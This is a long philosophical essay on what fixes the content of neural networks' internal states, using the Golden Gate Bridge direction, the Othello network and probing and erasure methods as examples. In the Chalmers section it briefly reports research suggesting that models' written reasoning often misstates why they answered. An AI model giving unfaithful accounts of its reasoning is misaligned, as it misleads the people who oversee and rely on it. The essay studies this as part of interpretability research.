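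Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. If the speaker also accepts "Carrots are blue", the interpreter should conclude that "blue" means orange rather than ascribe a long list of strange beliefs. In Lewis's version, the interpreter ascribes beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with the speaker's history, which allows for an ordinary mistake where the evidence was misleading.

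Charity rules out many interpretations, but it can't rule out the swapped one, which makes the same sentences true and so makes the speaker right just as often. Davidson accepted this. He thought that a theory of meaning has to get the truth conditions of whole sentences right, and that assigning reference to single words is only a means to that end.

### Natural properties

Lewis wanted a stronger reply. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them really resemble one another. He held that when several interpretations fit use equally well, the correct one assigns the more natural properties. Orange is more natural than orange\*, because orange things look alike, while orange\* things have nothing in common except that an arbitrary list pairs them with orange things.

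Lewis thinks the world itself makes some properties more natural than others, whether or not anyone says so, so this constraint is not just another sentence for Putnam to reinterpret. It is less clear why meaning should follow naturalness. If a speaker's use fits two properties exactly, it seems to be luck that the speaker means the more natural one. Lewis would probably answer that any account of reference has to leave something unexplained, and that his at least gives the right results about cats and cherries.

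Naturalness helps less with the contents that researchers have to choose between. *Rabbit* is probably more natural than *attached part of a rabbit*, but it isn't obvious whether *the Golden Gate Bridge* is more natural than the name as a string of letters, which we can define exactly in a few words. If two candidates are equally natural, Lewis's reply doesn't determine which one is the content.

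### Solving for an AI system's attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies radical interpretation to AI. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, while Lewis's knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to "solve for the rest". Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out this task, since nobody has all those facts about a person. But researchers do have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network. Chalmers proposes to start from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment, and to work out its *propositional attitudes*. These are states such as beliefs and goals, which relate a system to a proposition. He allows for generalised versions that don't require a mind.

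Chalmers thinks a list of active concepts isn't enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. And if it represents that a group is often denied loans, we need to know whether it believes this or wants it. His long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might state that its goal is to win, that it gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and that it therefore has the goal of making that move.

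The computational data rule out some interpretations that behaviour leaves open. With these data, an interpreter can tell a language model from a giant table that stores all the model's answers. The data could also show that a model's explanation of its own answer is false. Chalmers cites results from Miles Turpin and colleagues which suggest that models' written reasoning often misstates why they gave an answer. An interpreter who had only the text might believe that reasoning.

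Chalmers's best example is an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play the board game Othello. Someone who saw only its moves might suspect that it had just learned which moves tend to follow which. Li's team trained probes that could read the state of the board from the network's activations. They then changed the activations so that a probe would report a white tile where there was a black one, and the network made moves that suited the altered board. This counts against the suggestion that the network had information about the board but didn't use it.

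But the extra data still leave more than one interpretation of the Othello network open. Reflecting the board across the diagonal from a1 to h8 swaps c4 with d3, keeps the starting position the same, and turns every legal game into another legal game. We could therefore interpret the state labelled "black on c4" as meaning black on d3, the output "c4" as a move to d3, and so on for every square. This interpretation fits the weights, the activations, the interventions and all possible games. Neither charity nor naturalness counts against it, because the network plays just as well under this interpretation and d3 is as natural a square as c4.

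One objection is that people use "c4" for one particular square, and the network learned the label from game records that follow this convention. Chalmers could accept this, since his data include history and environment. He also says that theories based on use often leave "many indeterminacies", and that theorists increasingly combine use with the information a state carries about its causes. But then the convention, rather than the computation inside the network, settles which square the state refers to.

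### Matching patterns of relations

Another remedy is to look at how a network's states are related to one another. A *structural correspondence* pairs states with things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. On a good map, dots that are closer together stand for towns that are closer together. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to have strong connections, so the pattern of connection strengths matches the pattern of distances between places. On the structural view, a state means what it is paired with in such a correspondence, at least if certain further conditions hold.

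Structural accounts are appealing partly because they might let a system refer to things it has never encountered. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a clever octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two people on desert islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to take over from one of them and send sensible replies about coconuts. But it has never encountered a coconut, and Bender and Koller conclude that it has no idea what the messages mean. Defenders of structural accounts reply that if the octopus's internal states are related to one another as coconuts, palms and beaches are, then it may represent coconuts.

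Structure would also rule out many swaps. If closeness between states has to match distance between cities, we can't swap only the labels "Paris" and "Tokyo".

The mathematician Max Newman raised the main objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose a network has three states, two close together and the third far from both. Take any three things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a cherry and last Tuesday. We can define a relation, *linked*, that holds only between the bridge and the cherry. The three things now have the same structure as the three states. We can always do this if there are enough things, so if we know only that a network's states match *some* relation in the world, we know almost nothing except how many things there are. The swapped interpretation of "is orange" works the same way, since we invented *orange\**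 to carry the old pattern over to new objects.

A defender of structure therefore has to say which relations count. Lewis would count only natural ones, while Williams asks which correspondences the system *exploits*.

### Which correspondences a system exploits

Williams accepts that correspondences are easy to find and, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, sets two conditions that a correspondence must meet. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the internal states. Neurons may differ slightly in hue, and their hues may happen to match something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to hue. Second, the system's success at its task must depend on how good the match is. Distances among the activation patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not explain how the frog catches flies.

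Many of the findings Williams surveys show only that a correspondence exists. In one study, colour words produced patterns in three language models whose similarities and differences modestly matched those among the colours themselves. In another, researchers trained probes to read the dates and locations of events and landmarks from models' activations. Either correspondence could be a side effect of word statistics, because people write about the world in ways that reflect its structure.

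Williams takes a study by Jack Merullo and colleagues as a hint that models can be sensitive to relations between activations. The team studied models that could give the capital of Poland when given the capital of France as an example. At certain layers, the models in effect added a particular list of numbers to the activation, which moved them from "Poland" towards "Warsaw". When the team added the same list to an activation that would have led to "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams suggests testing each claimed correspondence separately.

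Williams discusses success using a study by Yida Chen and colleagues, who used probes to find what looked like latitude and longitude in two models. They pushed activations towards or away from a city's true coordinates and asked the models which country the city was in. Pushing away made the answers much worse, and pushing towards made them slightly better. Williams questions whether true answers should count as successes, as the team assumed. He thinks a success for these models is a probable answer, because they had learned only to predict text. He also notes that the team never tested whether the activations correspond instead to the statistics of place names.

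The kind of comparison Williams proposes could help decide whether the model's states represent geography or word statistics, but it couldn't rule out a swap in which cities they refer to. Suppose we map the world's cities one-to-one onto one another, and define the *distance\** between two cities as the ordinary distance between the cities mapped onto them. Any change that makes the model's states match distances better also makes them match distances\* better, because it is the same match described in two ways. Williams can reply that only ordinary distance explains the model's success. That seems right, but the explanation starts from a task, such as naming the country Tokyo is in, and we describe that task in words whose reference we already take for granted.

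### Measuring how much structure settles

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tried to measure how far relational structure removes ambiguity. The paper defines a representation's ambiguity as the uncertainty about its interpretation that remains once we know the representation, written H(*I*|*R*). This is log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, when there are ten equally likely interpretations, and zero when only one is possible.

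The experiment used small networks that classify handwritten digits and have one output neuron for each digit from 0 to 9. Lässig created 1,000 networks for each of three conditions: no training, ordinary training, and training with *dropout*, which randomly switches off a fifth of the hidden neurons at a time. Each output neuron has a list of 50 incoming weights, and Lässig computed how nearly the lists point in the same direction for every pair of output neurons in a network. Lässig then shuffled the neurons and tried to use the resulting table of similarities to recover which digit each one stood for.

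One method compared a network's table with the average of the tables from five networks whose labels were known. It tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten neurons and kept the one that fitted the average best. The other method trained a separate network to predict the digit from the table.

| Condition | Best match with the reference | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 38% | 25% |
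| No training | 12% | 10% |

Chance is 10%. The perfect score comes from only ten test networks, but it is still striking, especially since networks trained with and without dropout recognised digits about equally well. Two networks can perform a task equally well but differ greatly in how much their structure reveals about which neuron stands for what.

Symmetry again sets a limit. When Lässig used only two output neurons from each dropout network, the matching did no better than chance, because a table of similarities between two things looks the same when they are swapped. Larger groups did better relative to chance. In a second experiment, a decoder estimated how far each input neuron's pixel was from the image's centre, and explained up to 84% of the variation. But pixels in mirror-image positions are equally far from the centre, so this result doesn't show that the structure distinguishes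 left from right.

Lässig argues that the decoders discover structure instead of imposing it, and the results from the untrained networks support this. But the decoders learned which digit was which from the labels on the reference networks. If someone had exchanged those labels, calling every 3 a 7 and so on, the same procedure would have recovered the exchanged labels with the same perfect accuracy. Lässig acknowledges that the experiment measures ambiguity *given a context*, which includes the kind of network, the dataset and what the decoder is meant to find. He reports that a classifier identified which of two datasets dropout networks had been trained on, using their output weights, with 99.8% accuracy. He suggests that a decoder trained on many kinds of network might also learn to infer the context, but such a decoder would still learn its labels from people.

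Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched groups of images to words without a labelled reference. They took a vision model's average activations for each group and a language model's activations for each word, then looked for the pairing that best preserved the distances within each model. If cats are closer to dogs than to aeroplanes in both models, that helps identify which group of images shows cats. With ten categories, where chance is 10%, the best vision model reached 80% accuracy on one dataset and 100% on another. When an algorithm also grouped the images, the best result was 51.1%.

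So patterns of similarity can be distinctive enough to identify their members, which makes Newman's objection look less serious in practice. However, the researchers chose which relation to compare on each side, and Newman said a structuralist must make exactly that choice. Accuracy also fell for larger sets of categories, even though they selected sets in which the correct pairing was known to fit well. Schnaus and colleagues add that symmetry can leave several equally good pairings.

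### Does convergence show shared reference?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Their main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, they found the ten images that a vision model placed nearest to the image and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the caption, then counted how many of these images and captions belonged together. There were more matches when the language model was more capable.

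Researchers disagree about how much convergence there is. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some measures give wide networks high scores even when their representations are unrelated. Reporting the best score across all pairs of layers also favours deep networks, because they have more pairs. They corrected the scores by comparing them with scores for randomly shuffled pairs. This lowered the correlation between scores and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure of overall structure, but left it near 0.85 for a measure of overlap between neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

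Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even that. With ten neighbours, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they enlarged the comparison set from 1,024 items to 15 million. The overlap remained stable when they enlarged the neighbourhoods in proportion. As the nearest neighbour of a car, both models may pick the only other car in a small set, but in a large set the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their overlap, so Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

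In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies conflict partly because their tests differ in strength. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of millions than in a set of a thousand, so matching them in the larger set requires agreement at a finer scale. They also show that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in overall structure kept its direction, so they regard convergence of overall structure as an open question.

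Even complete convergence would not show that the models refer to the same things. Landau and Keren argued in July 2026 that alignment shows that systems organise information in similar ways but doesn't fix what any state is about. The disjunction problem remains, because if two models both place a badly lit horse among the dogs, their agreement raises the alignment score whether or not it is a shared mistake. A long chain of causes also links a dog to an activation, including the light the dog reflects and the image that light forms, and similar structure could come from any point along the chain. Landau and Keren think researchers would also need to identify the states that carry content, find out how later processing uses them, and explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task.

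Convergence still has some bearing on whether a language model's states are about the world or about texts describing it. An image model that never learned from text can't have taken its structure from word statistics. If a language model has the same broad structure, the most likely explanation is that both reflect the things people photograph and describe. But the language model might reflect them only because texts do, so its states could still be about texts.

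A lack of convergence also would not show that two models refer to different things. A botanist and a small child can both talk about the oak in the garden, although the botanist considers oaks similar to beeches and chestnuts while the child considers them similar to anything good for climbing.

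## Whether causes, training and function fix content

The botanist and the child can both talk about the oak because both have stood in front of the same tree. This causal history is not part of how they use the word now, and it might rule out the swapped interpretations. A network's causal history might also determine whether a direction in its activations means the Golden Gate Bridge or text about the bridge.

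### Why a list of causes isn't enough

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Both flies and small pellets can cause the state that makes a frog flick out its tongue. The theory therefore gives that state the content *fly or pellet*, so a frog that flicks its tongue at a pellet is right, although we would like to say that it mistook the pellet for a fly. This is Fodor's disjunction problem, which came up earlier with the badly lit horse.

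Suppose that the bridge direction is active on a novel in which a Golden Gate Bridge crosses a canyon on Mars, and on a tourist's message about the "Goldn Gate Brige". The direction is wrong only about the novel if it means the real bridge, and wrong only about the message if it means the correctly spelled name. Under the simple causal theory, it is right about both, because it then means *the bridge, or a fictional namesake, or a misspelling*.

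Sometimes a state is caused by something it isn't about, without any mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mick talks about a childhood dog, which reminds Scott of a childhood cat. Scott's thought is about the cat, although talk of a dog caused it. Similarly, a passage on fog might activate the bridge direction because the bridge is relevant to what comes next.

Fred Dretske started from information instead of causes. In his sense, a doorbell *indicates* that someone is at the door if, in the circumstances, it never rings unless someone is there. If squirrels learn to ring it, it no longer indicates that someone is there. Indication can't be wrong, so to allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it.

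He then found a problem with his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down to the oxygen-free sediment they need. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that the magnets misrepresented where the sediment is. We could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. A text-only model is in a similar position, because all its information about the bridge comes through text.

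Dretske suggested that a creature represents a distant thing, rather than the nearby signs of it, if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that thing, because then no fixed list of signs could be the content. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is fixed after all. For a network whose weights no longer change, the list is fixed when training ends.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) summarises Fodor's own solution, which looks at which causal links depend on others. A cleverly painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras do. The mule's link to the thought depends on the zebra's link but not vice versa, so the thought is about zebras. This handles the misspelling well, since it presumably activates the bridge direction only because the correct spelling does. It gives less support to the view that the direction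 means the bridge. In a text-only model, the bridge affects the direction only through texts, and the same texts would still activate the direction if the bridge they described had never existed. The bridge's link therefore seems to depend on the texts' link, which would mean that the direction is about the texts. In models that also process photographs, the bridge can affect the direction through images as well, and the order of dependence is less clear.

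### What a state was selected to do

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. Many philosophers of biology conclude that pumping is a heart's function, and that a heart too damaged to pump still has that function. *Teleosemantics* applies this idea to content, holding that what a state represents depends on what natural selection, learning or a similar process selected it to do. This allows a state to misrepresent, much as a damaged heart can fail to perform its function.

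The main theories assign different contents to the frog's state because they look for its function in different places. Ruth Millikan looks at the *consumer* of a representation, the system that uses it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates her approach with monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey produces the call and others respond, and the call's content is the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. In the frog, the consumer is whatever throws the tongue and swallows the catch. Snapping has helped frogs only when there was food in front of them, so on her view the state means roughly *frog food there*, and a snap at a pellet is a mistake.

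It is less clear how much else belongs in that content. Snapping helped only if the object was also non-poisonous and slow enough to catch. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) considers this worry about his own theory and replies that causal explanations don't normally mention every condition that had to hold.

Karen Neander instead ties a state's content to what the state has the function of responding to. She argues that a toad's visual state represents something *small, dark and moving*. Such states helped toads catch flies, but the toads' eyes responded to the flies' size, shade and movement, not to their nutritional value. On this view, a toad that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly but eaten the wrong thing. The pattern of light on the retina also causes the state, so Neander needs a further condition to exclude that pattern from the content.

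Shea combines the two approaches. He first identifies an outcome that natural selection, learning or the animal's own survival has stabilised, such as catching a fly at a certain spot. He then asks which of an internal state's correlations most directly explains how the animal achieves that outcome. The frog's state correlates more tightly with a pattern on its retina than with flies, but the pattern explains the catch only because it correlates with a fly. So the state represents a fly. The content *object worth eating* is too broad, because frogs use other internal states to catch other prey.

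Shea admits that his theory doesn't decide between *fly* and *flying nutritious object*, or whether "fly" includes flying invertebrates that aren't insects. He calls the content "flyish" and thinks a system this simple shouldn't have more exact content. Egan's case against naturalistic content relies on this kind of indeterminacy. But Shea's theory does rule out pellets and retinal patterns, whatever an interpreter's purposes are, so a little indeterminacy isn't enough to show that content is just a gloss, as she claims.

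Shea also thinks that a state can represent something that has never affected it. Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimus that are attracted to the red light of sunset. They climb hills to reach it, which keeps them away from the snorfs that hunt in the valleys. No living kimu has met a snorf. Pietroski thinks the kimus represent only redness, but Shea accepts that such simple creatures would represent the snorf-free direction. If he is right, a model's lack of contact with the bridge doesn't by itself prevent its states from representing it.

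### Swampman and the copied network

Suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble a perfect physical copy of a living person. Donald Davidson made this thought experiment famous in 1987. The copy, Swampman, walks and talks as the original does, and most people feel that he has thoughts. But nothing selected his internal states to do anything, so teleosemantics implies that they have no content. *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* points out that Shea and Neander want to explain representation as cognitive science understands it, so they can give little weight to our feelings about an imaginary case. We might also feel that Swampman is human, although he has no human ancestors.

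Shea also has a more conciliatory answer. On his theory, functions can come from learning and from what helps an individual survive, as well as from evolution. Swampman's states therefore have no content when he first forms, but they can begin to acquire it once he starts to deal with his surroundings.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe a version for language models, in which an untrained model's random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. The two models would produce the same text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the untrained model's states are about nothing, because it has no history that makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Brief training would begin to change this.

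Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds it hard to accept that two identical models could differ in whether they refer to anything. Developers usually train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it with human feedback. Suppose only fine-tuning can connect a model to the world, but it leaves the weights unchanged because they were already optimal. The models before and after fine-tuning would then be identical, yet only the fine-tuned one could refer to anything. Because people constantly copy models and back them up, Søgaard thinks absurd cases would soon follow.

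Copying seems less of a problem than he suggests, because a copy of a fine-tuned model has the fine-tuning in its past, much as a new heart gets its function from earlier hearts. The unchanged model is a harder case. Biologists recognise selection that preserves a trait by removing harmful variants, but it's unclear whether a training run that changed nothing removed anything. If history matters in this way, working out what a network's states mean would require knowing how the network was made, as well as its weights and activations.

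### Does predicting words give a state the function of tracking the world?

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in which each definition leads only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether language models have the same problem, since text is all they receive. They first argue that the models have causal links to the world, because people who dealt with the world wrote the text. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium either, but they can think about it because others have passed on what they know.

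Having the *function* of tracking the world is harder for a model. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-word prediction a model's *proximate* function, and its standard of success is purely linguistic. They look for *ultimate* functions that a model performs by predicting words, and give two arguments that some of these functions involve the world.

Their main argument is about fine-tuning. Suppose judges choose the more truthful answer from each pair, and developers adjust the model to make the chosen answers more likely. The adjustment favours internal states that help the model give true answers, so those states acquire the function of carrying information about the facts. A model that still makes mistakes can have such states, just as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping.

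But judges can reward only what they *believe* is true. If a crew painted the bridge blue last night and the judges haven't heard, they will still choose the answer "orange". By Shea's standard, agreement with the judges' beliefs explains the reward more directly than truth does. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges are applying a standard of truth, and would withdraw their verdict if they saw the new paint. That is a good reason to say that the judges care about the bridge's actual color, but a weaker reason to say that the model's states have the function of tracking it, because nobody withdrew the reward and it has already shaped the weights.

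Their second argument, which they call more controversial, is that a network can predict text more efficiently if it tracks the situation behind the words, because there are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Their best case is the Othello network, which learned to track the board from lists of moves alone. They accept that games are special and that training on ordinary text probably leads networks to track situations only in limited domains.

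Othello is also special because the list of moves completely determines the position, so a state about the board and a state about what the list implies would always be right or wrong together. The Othello network's input never went out of date, as texts about the bridge can.

Training on photographs doesn't automatically solve the problem either. CLIP, an image model, learned to match pictures with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gave its states the function of tracking the world, because success in training depended only on matching them correctly. For example, an old photograph of an orange bridge still matches its caption after the bridge turns blue.

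Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the internal states of language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation. The Othello network meets two of them, because its states carry information about the board, which probes read with an error rate of only 1.7%, and also affect its moves. Training is also a kind of selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce the model's errors. Unlike mutations, changes to the weights aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this doesn't matter, since evolution and training both create a difference between success and failure.

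They also reject the objection that models that only predict words can't represent anything else. A model might represent physics because that helps it predict the next word of a physics textbook. The thing represented also doesn't have to cause the state directly. A barometer's reading can represent a coming storm, although falling air pressure causes both.

This is a good case that some states represent *something*. It is a weaker guide to what they represent, because a state that carries information about the bridge also carries information about texts, and training selected it for its effects on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière, however, regard the traditional worries about determinate content as misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations.

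### Meaning from the linguistic community

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) thinks it would be odd if meaning depended on fine-tuning, a fairly marginal procedure that isn't what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance is a separate question from meaning, since very simple animals have meaningful internal states, and that a small change in training can introduce a new standard of correctness.

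Grindrod prefers to ask what makes *words* meaningful. Words already have meanings in a language before any particular speaker uses them. Drawing on Gareth Evans's account of names and Millikan's account of language, he argues that a model can use "Golden Gate Bridge" meaningfully because the model takes part in a practice that people established. On Evans's account, models couldn't sustain such a practice as people who know the bridge do, but they could still use the name.

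This is plausible for a model's sentences, but it doesn't transfer easily to its activations, because nobody has a practice of using the direction as English speakers have for the name. Grindrod himself doubts that models are sources of the kind of meaning thoughts have.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, offer an account that could cover both. They imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The network's calculations don't explain this, because similar ones could have estimated her politics or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever point instead to the network's causal history, in which developers trained it to match scores that human credit assessors had given. They are *externalists*, who hold that meaning depends partly on facts outside the system.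 They think existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on human beings and need a more abstract form before they can apply to AI.

For names, they propose that a system can refer to the *dominant causal source* of the relevant information in its training data. The bridge is plausibly the dominant source of what people write about it, so the bridge direction could refer to the bridge. But a few widely copied guidebooks might have caused most of those passages more directly. Something has to make the bridge, rather than the guidebooks, the source that counts, and the same problem arose for the bacteria.

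### The argument from missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject all these ways of giving a model's words meaning. Their argument has two premises.

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs about what they mean.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.

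So what they produce has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with a speaker called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she can see the animal. Everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat and assumes she means the cricket bat. Most of us would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could belong to many possible languages. The intention needn't be conscious, and it's enough if Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say the word.

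To support the second premise, they argue that a model's training concerns only which tokens follow which, so any beliefs it has are about that. They also say that a model encodes "bat" in the same list of numbers whichever meaning is relevant. This is true only of the initial list. Later layers adjust it to the context, so a model can be in different states when it writes about caves and about cricket. Whether either state is a concept of an animal or of a piece of equipment depends on what gives states their content, and an externalist won't accept that the training objective alone determines their content.

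Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider several replies.

*Deference.* If Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it, she has said something false about Peano, even if she knows nothing else about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen conclude that picking up a word from a community is enough to use it with the community's meaning, and that models do this too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Kripke's point that a speaker must *intend* to use a name as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. However, this example may show only that an intention to use a name differently can break its link with earlier use. A model without such an intention may not need an intention to preserve the link.

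If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name "Muhammad", Cappelen and Dever's principle seems to imply that the model refers to him even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. This objection is weaker if we apply the principle to the model's state in context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that most effects don't represent their causes, which is the reason for adding a theory of function.

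*Conceptual role.* A model may follow the rules for "and", but so does a simple electrical switch, which expresses no thoughts.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that a model's text can get its meaning from its training data, much as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond by imagining a community that writes exactly the sentences we do but means very different things by them. A model trained on that community's text would end up with the same weights as a model trained on ours, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. An externalist can agree about the weights and say that the two models' texts have different meanings because the models have different histories.

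In their view, a model's answers seem meaningful because we read them as if a competent speaker had written them, and we can learn truths by reading them this way. They compare this to reading a sentence that an ant accidentally traced in the sand. But the comparison leaves out the history that the other theories rely on. The ant's path had nothing to do with English, whereas the model was trained largely on sentences that people wrote and meant.

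### Does function presuppose representation?

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (March 2026), Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have states that represent. Wu accepts that natural selection can operate without representations, and that teleosemantics may explain what an existing representation means. But teleosemantics applies only to states that the rest of the system already uses in the right way, and Wu argues that an account of the first representation would have to explain this use.

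Wu's complaint is serious if "use" means using a state *as a sign* of something, but less so if we can describe the use without mentioning signs. A network starts with random weights, and at every step of training we can say which weights changed and how the changes affected its errors. Teleosemanticists would then have to say which of these arrangements of causes count as representation. The complaint does show that selection and later effects aren't enough, since every weight has a history of selection and affects what comes later, and most philosophers wouldn't say that every weight represents something.

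### Which candidate each theory selects

These theories weren't designed for the bridge direction, so the verdicts below come from applying them to the four candidates: the bridge, its name as a string, text about the bridge, and a raised chance of certain next words.

| Theory | Most likely content of the bridge direction |
|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | None of the four alone, because every cause is included |
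| Dretske's indicator functions | Text about the bridge, unless something excludes the nearer source |
| Fodor's dependence between causes | Text about the bridge in a text-only model, and unclear in a model that also takes images |
| Neander | Text about the bridge, or whatever features of the input the network detects |
| Millikan and Shea | Text about the bridge after training on prediction, and possibly the bridge after training for accuracy |
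| Coelho Mollo and Millière | The bridge, if fine-tuning rewarded accuracy on such subjects |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Something about the world, with no choice among finer candidates |
| Cappelen and Dever | The bridge, as the dominant source of the training text |
| Grindrod | The bridge for the model's written words, and no clear verdict on the direction |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | None, or at most correlations between tokens, which is closest to the next-word candidate |

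For a model that also takes images, "text" here means any input. None of the theories supports the view that the content is the name as a string, and Anthropic's results were already evidence against that view.

For Millikan and Shea, whether the direction represents the bridge or the text depends on what happened in training. If the training texts were always accurate, both contents explain every success equally well. If a few texts were out of date and training still rewarded the model for getting the bridge right, that would favour the bridge. Without such cases, Shea could treat the direction as he treats the frog's state and accept that its content is indeterminate between the two.

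## Tests of whether a network uses a state as a representation

On most theories of content, what a state represents depends partly on what it does for the system that contains it. Researchers can test what a state does in a trained network even if they know little about how the network was trained. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns conditions that many philosophers accept into experimental tests. She divides a network at one layer, so that the earlier part turns an input into an activation and the later part turns the activation into an output. The researcher specifies a task, which is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. Harding suggests that the activations at that layer represent a property P if they meet three criteria.

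- *Information.* The activations across the task's inputs carry information about P.
- *Use.* The system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation.* It is possible, at least in principle, for the activation on some input to misrepresent P.

Harding presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. She adds that they do little to explain what makes content determinate.

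### Probes and their controls

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe to predict P and tries it on new inputs. The probe's average error puts a lower limit on how much information the activations carry:

information about P ≥ H(P) − L

Here H(P) is our uncertainty about P before we see the activation, and L is the probe's average error on new inputs (its cross-entropy). If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(P) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the subject's number. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a different probe might succeed.

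A probe's success can also mislead, because activations preserve nearly everything about the input and a powerful enough probe could compute P itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. They give each word a random label, the same one each time the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. If a probe does well on the random labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. Harding sees control tasks as a way to choose probes that could plausibly stand in for the network's later layers, which presumably don't work from a memorised list. Researchers also train probes on an untrained network, to see how much a probe can extract when the network has learned nothing.

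These controls help establish whether a probe's success is due to the network or to the probe itself, but they don't distinguish between properties that occur together, such as a text being about the Golden Gate Bridge and containing its name. Researchers still need inputs like the café review to separate those.

### Erasing information

To test whether a system uses information about a property P, Harding proposes an intervention that makes every plausible probe less certain about P while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the system's output then gets worse, the system was using that information.

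In the version accepted for publication, Harding adds that the output must get worse "in an expected way", and gives a referee's example. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". Erasing grammatical number should move both towards 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its answer is worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

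One common method of erasure is *iterative null space projection*. A researcher trains a linear probe, which predicts P from weighted sums of the numbers in the activation, and removes the part of the activation that the probe uses. The researcher then trains another linear probe on what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe can predict P. Harding points out that a nonlinear probe may still recover P, and objects that the method can damage information about other properties.

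Erasing one feature from an activation can also change a probe's reading of another. Suppose an activation has two numbers, *x* and *y*. One probe uses *x* to detect whether a passage is about a particular bridge, and another uses *x* + *y* to detect whether the passage contains the bridge's name. On one passage *x* is 3 and *y* is 1, so the name probe reads 4. Setting *x* to 0 erases the topic but also lowers the name probe's reading to 1. If the model then performs worse, it may have been using the topic or the name.

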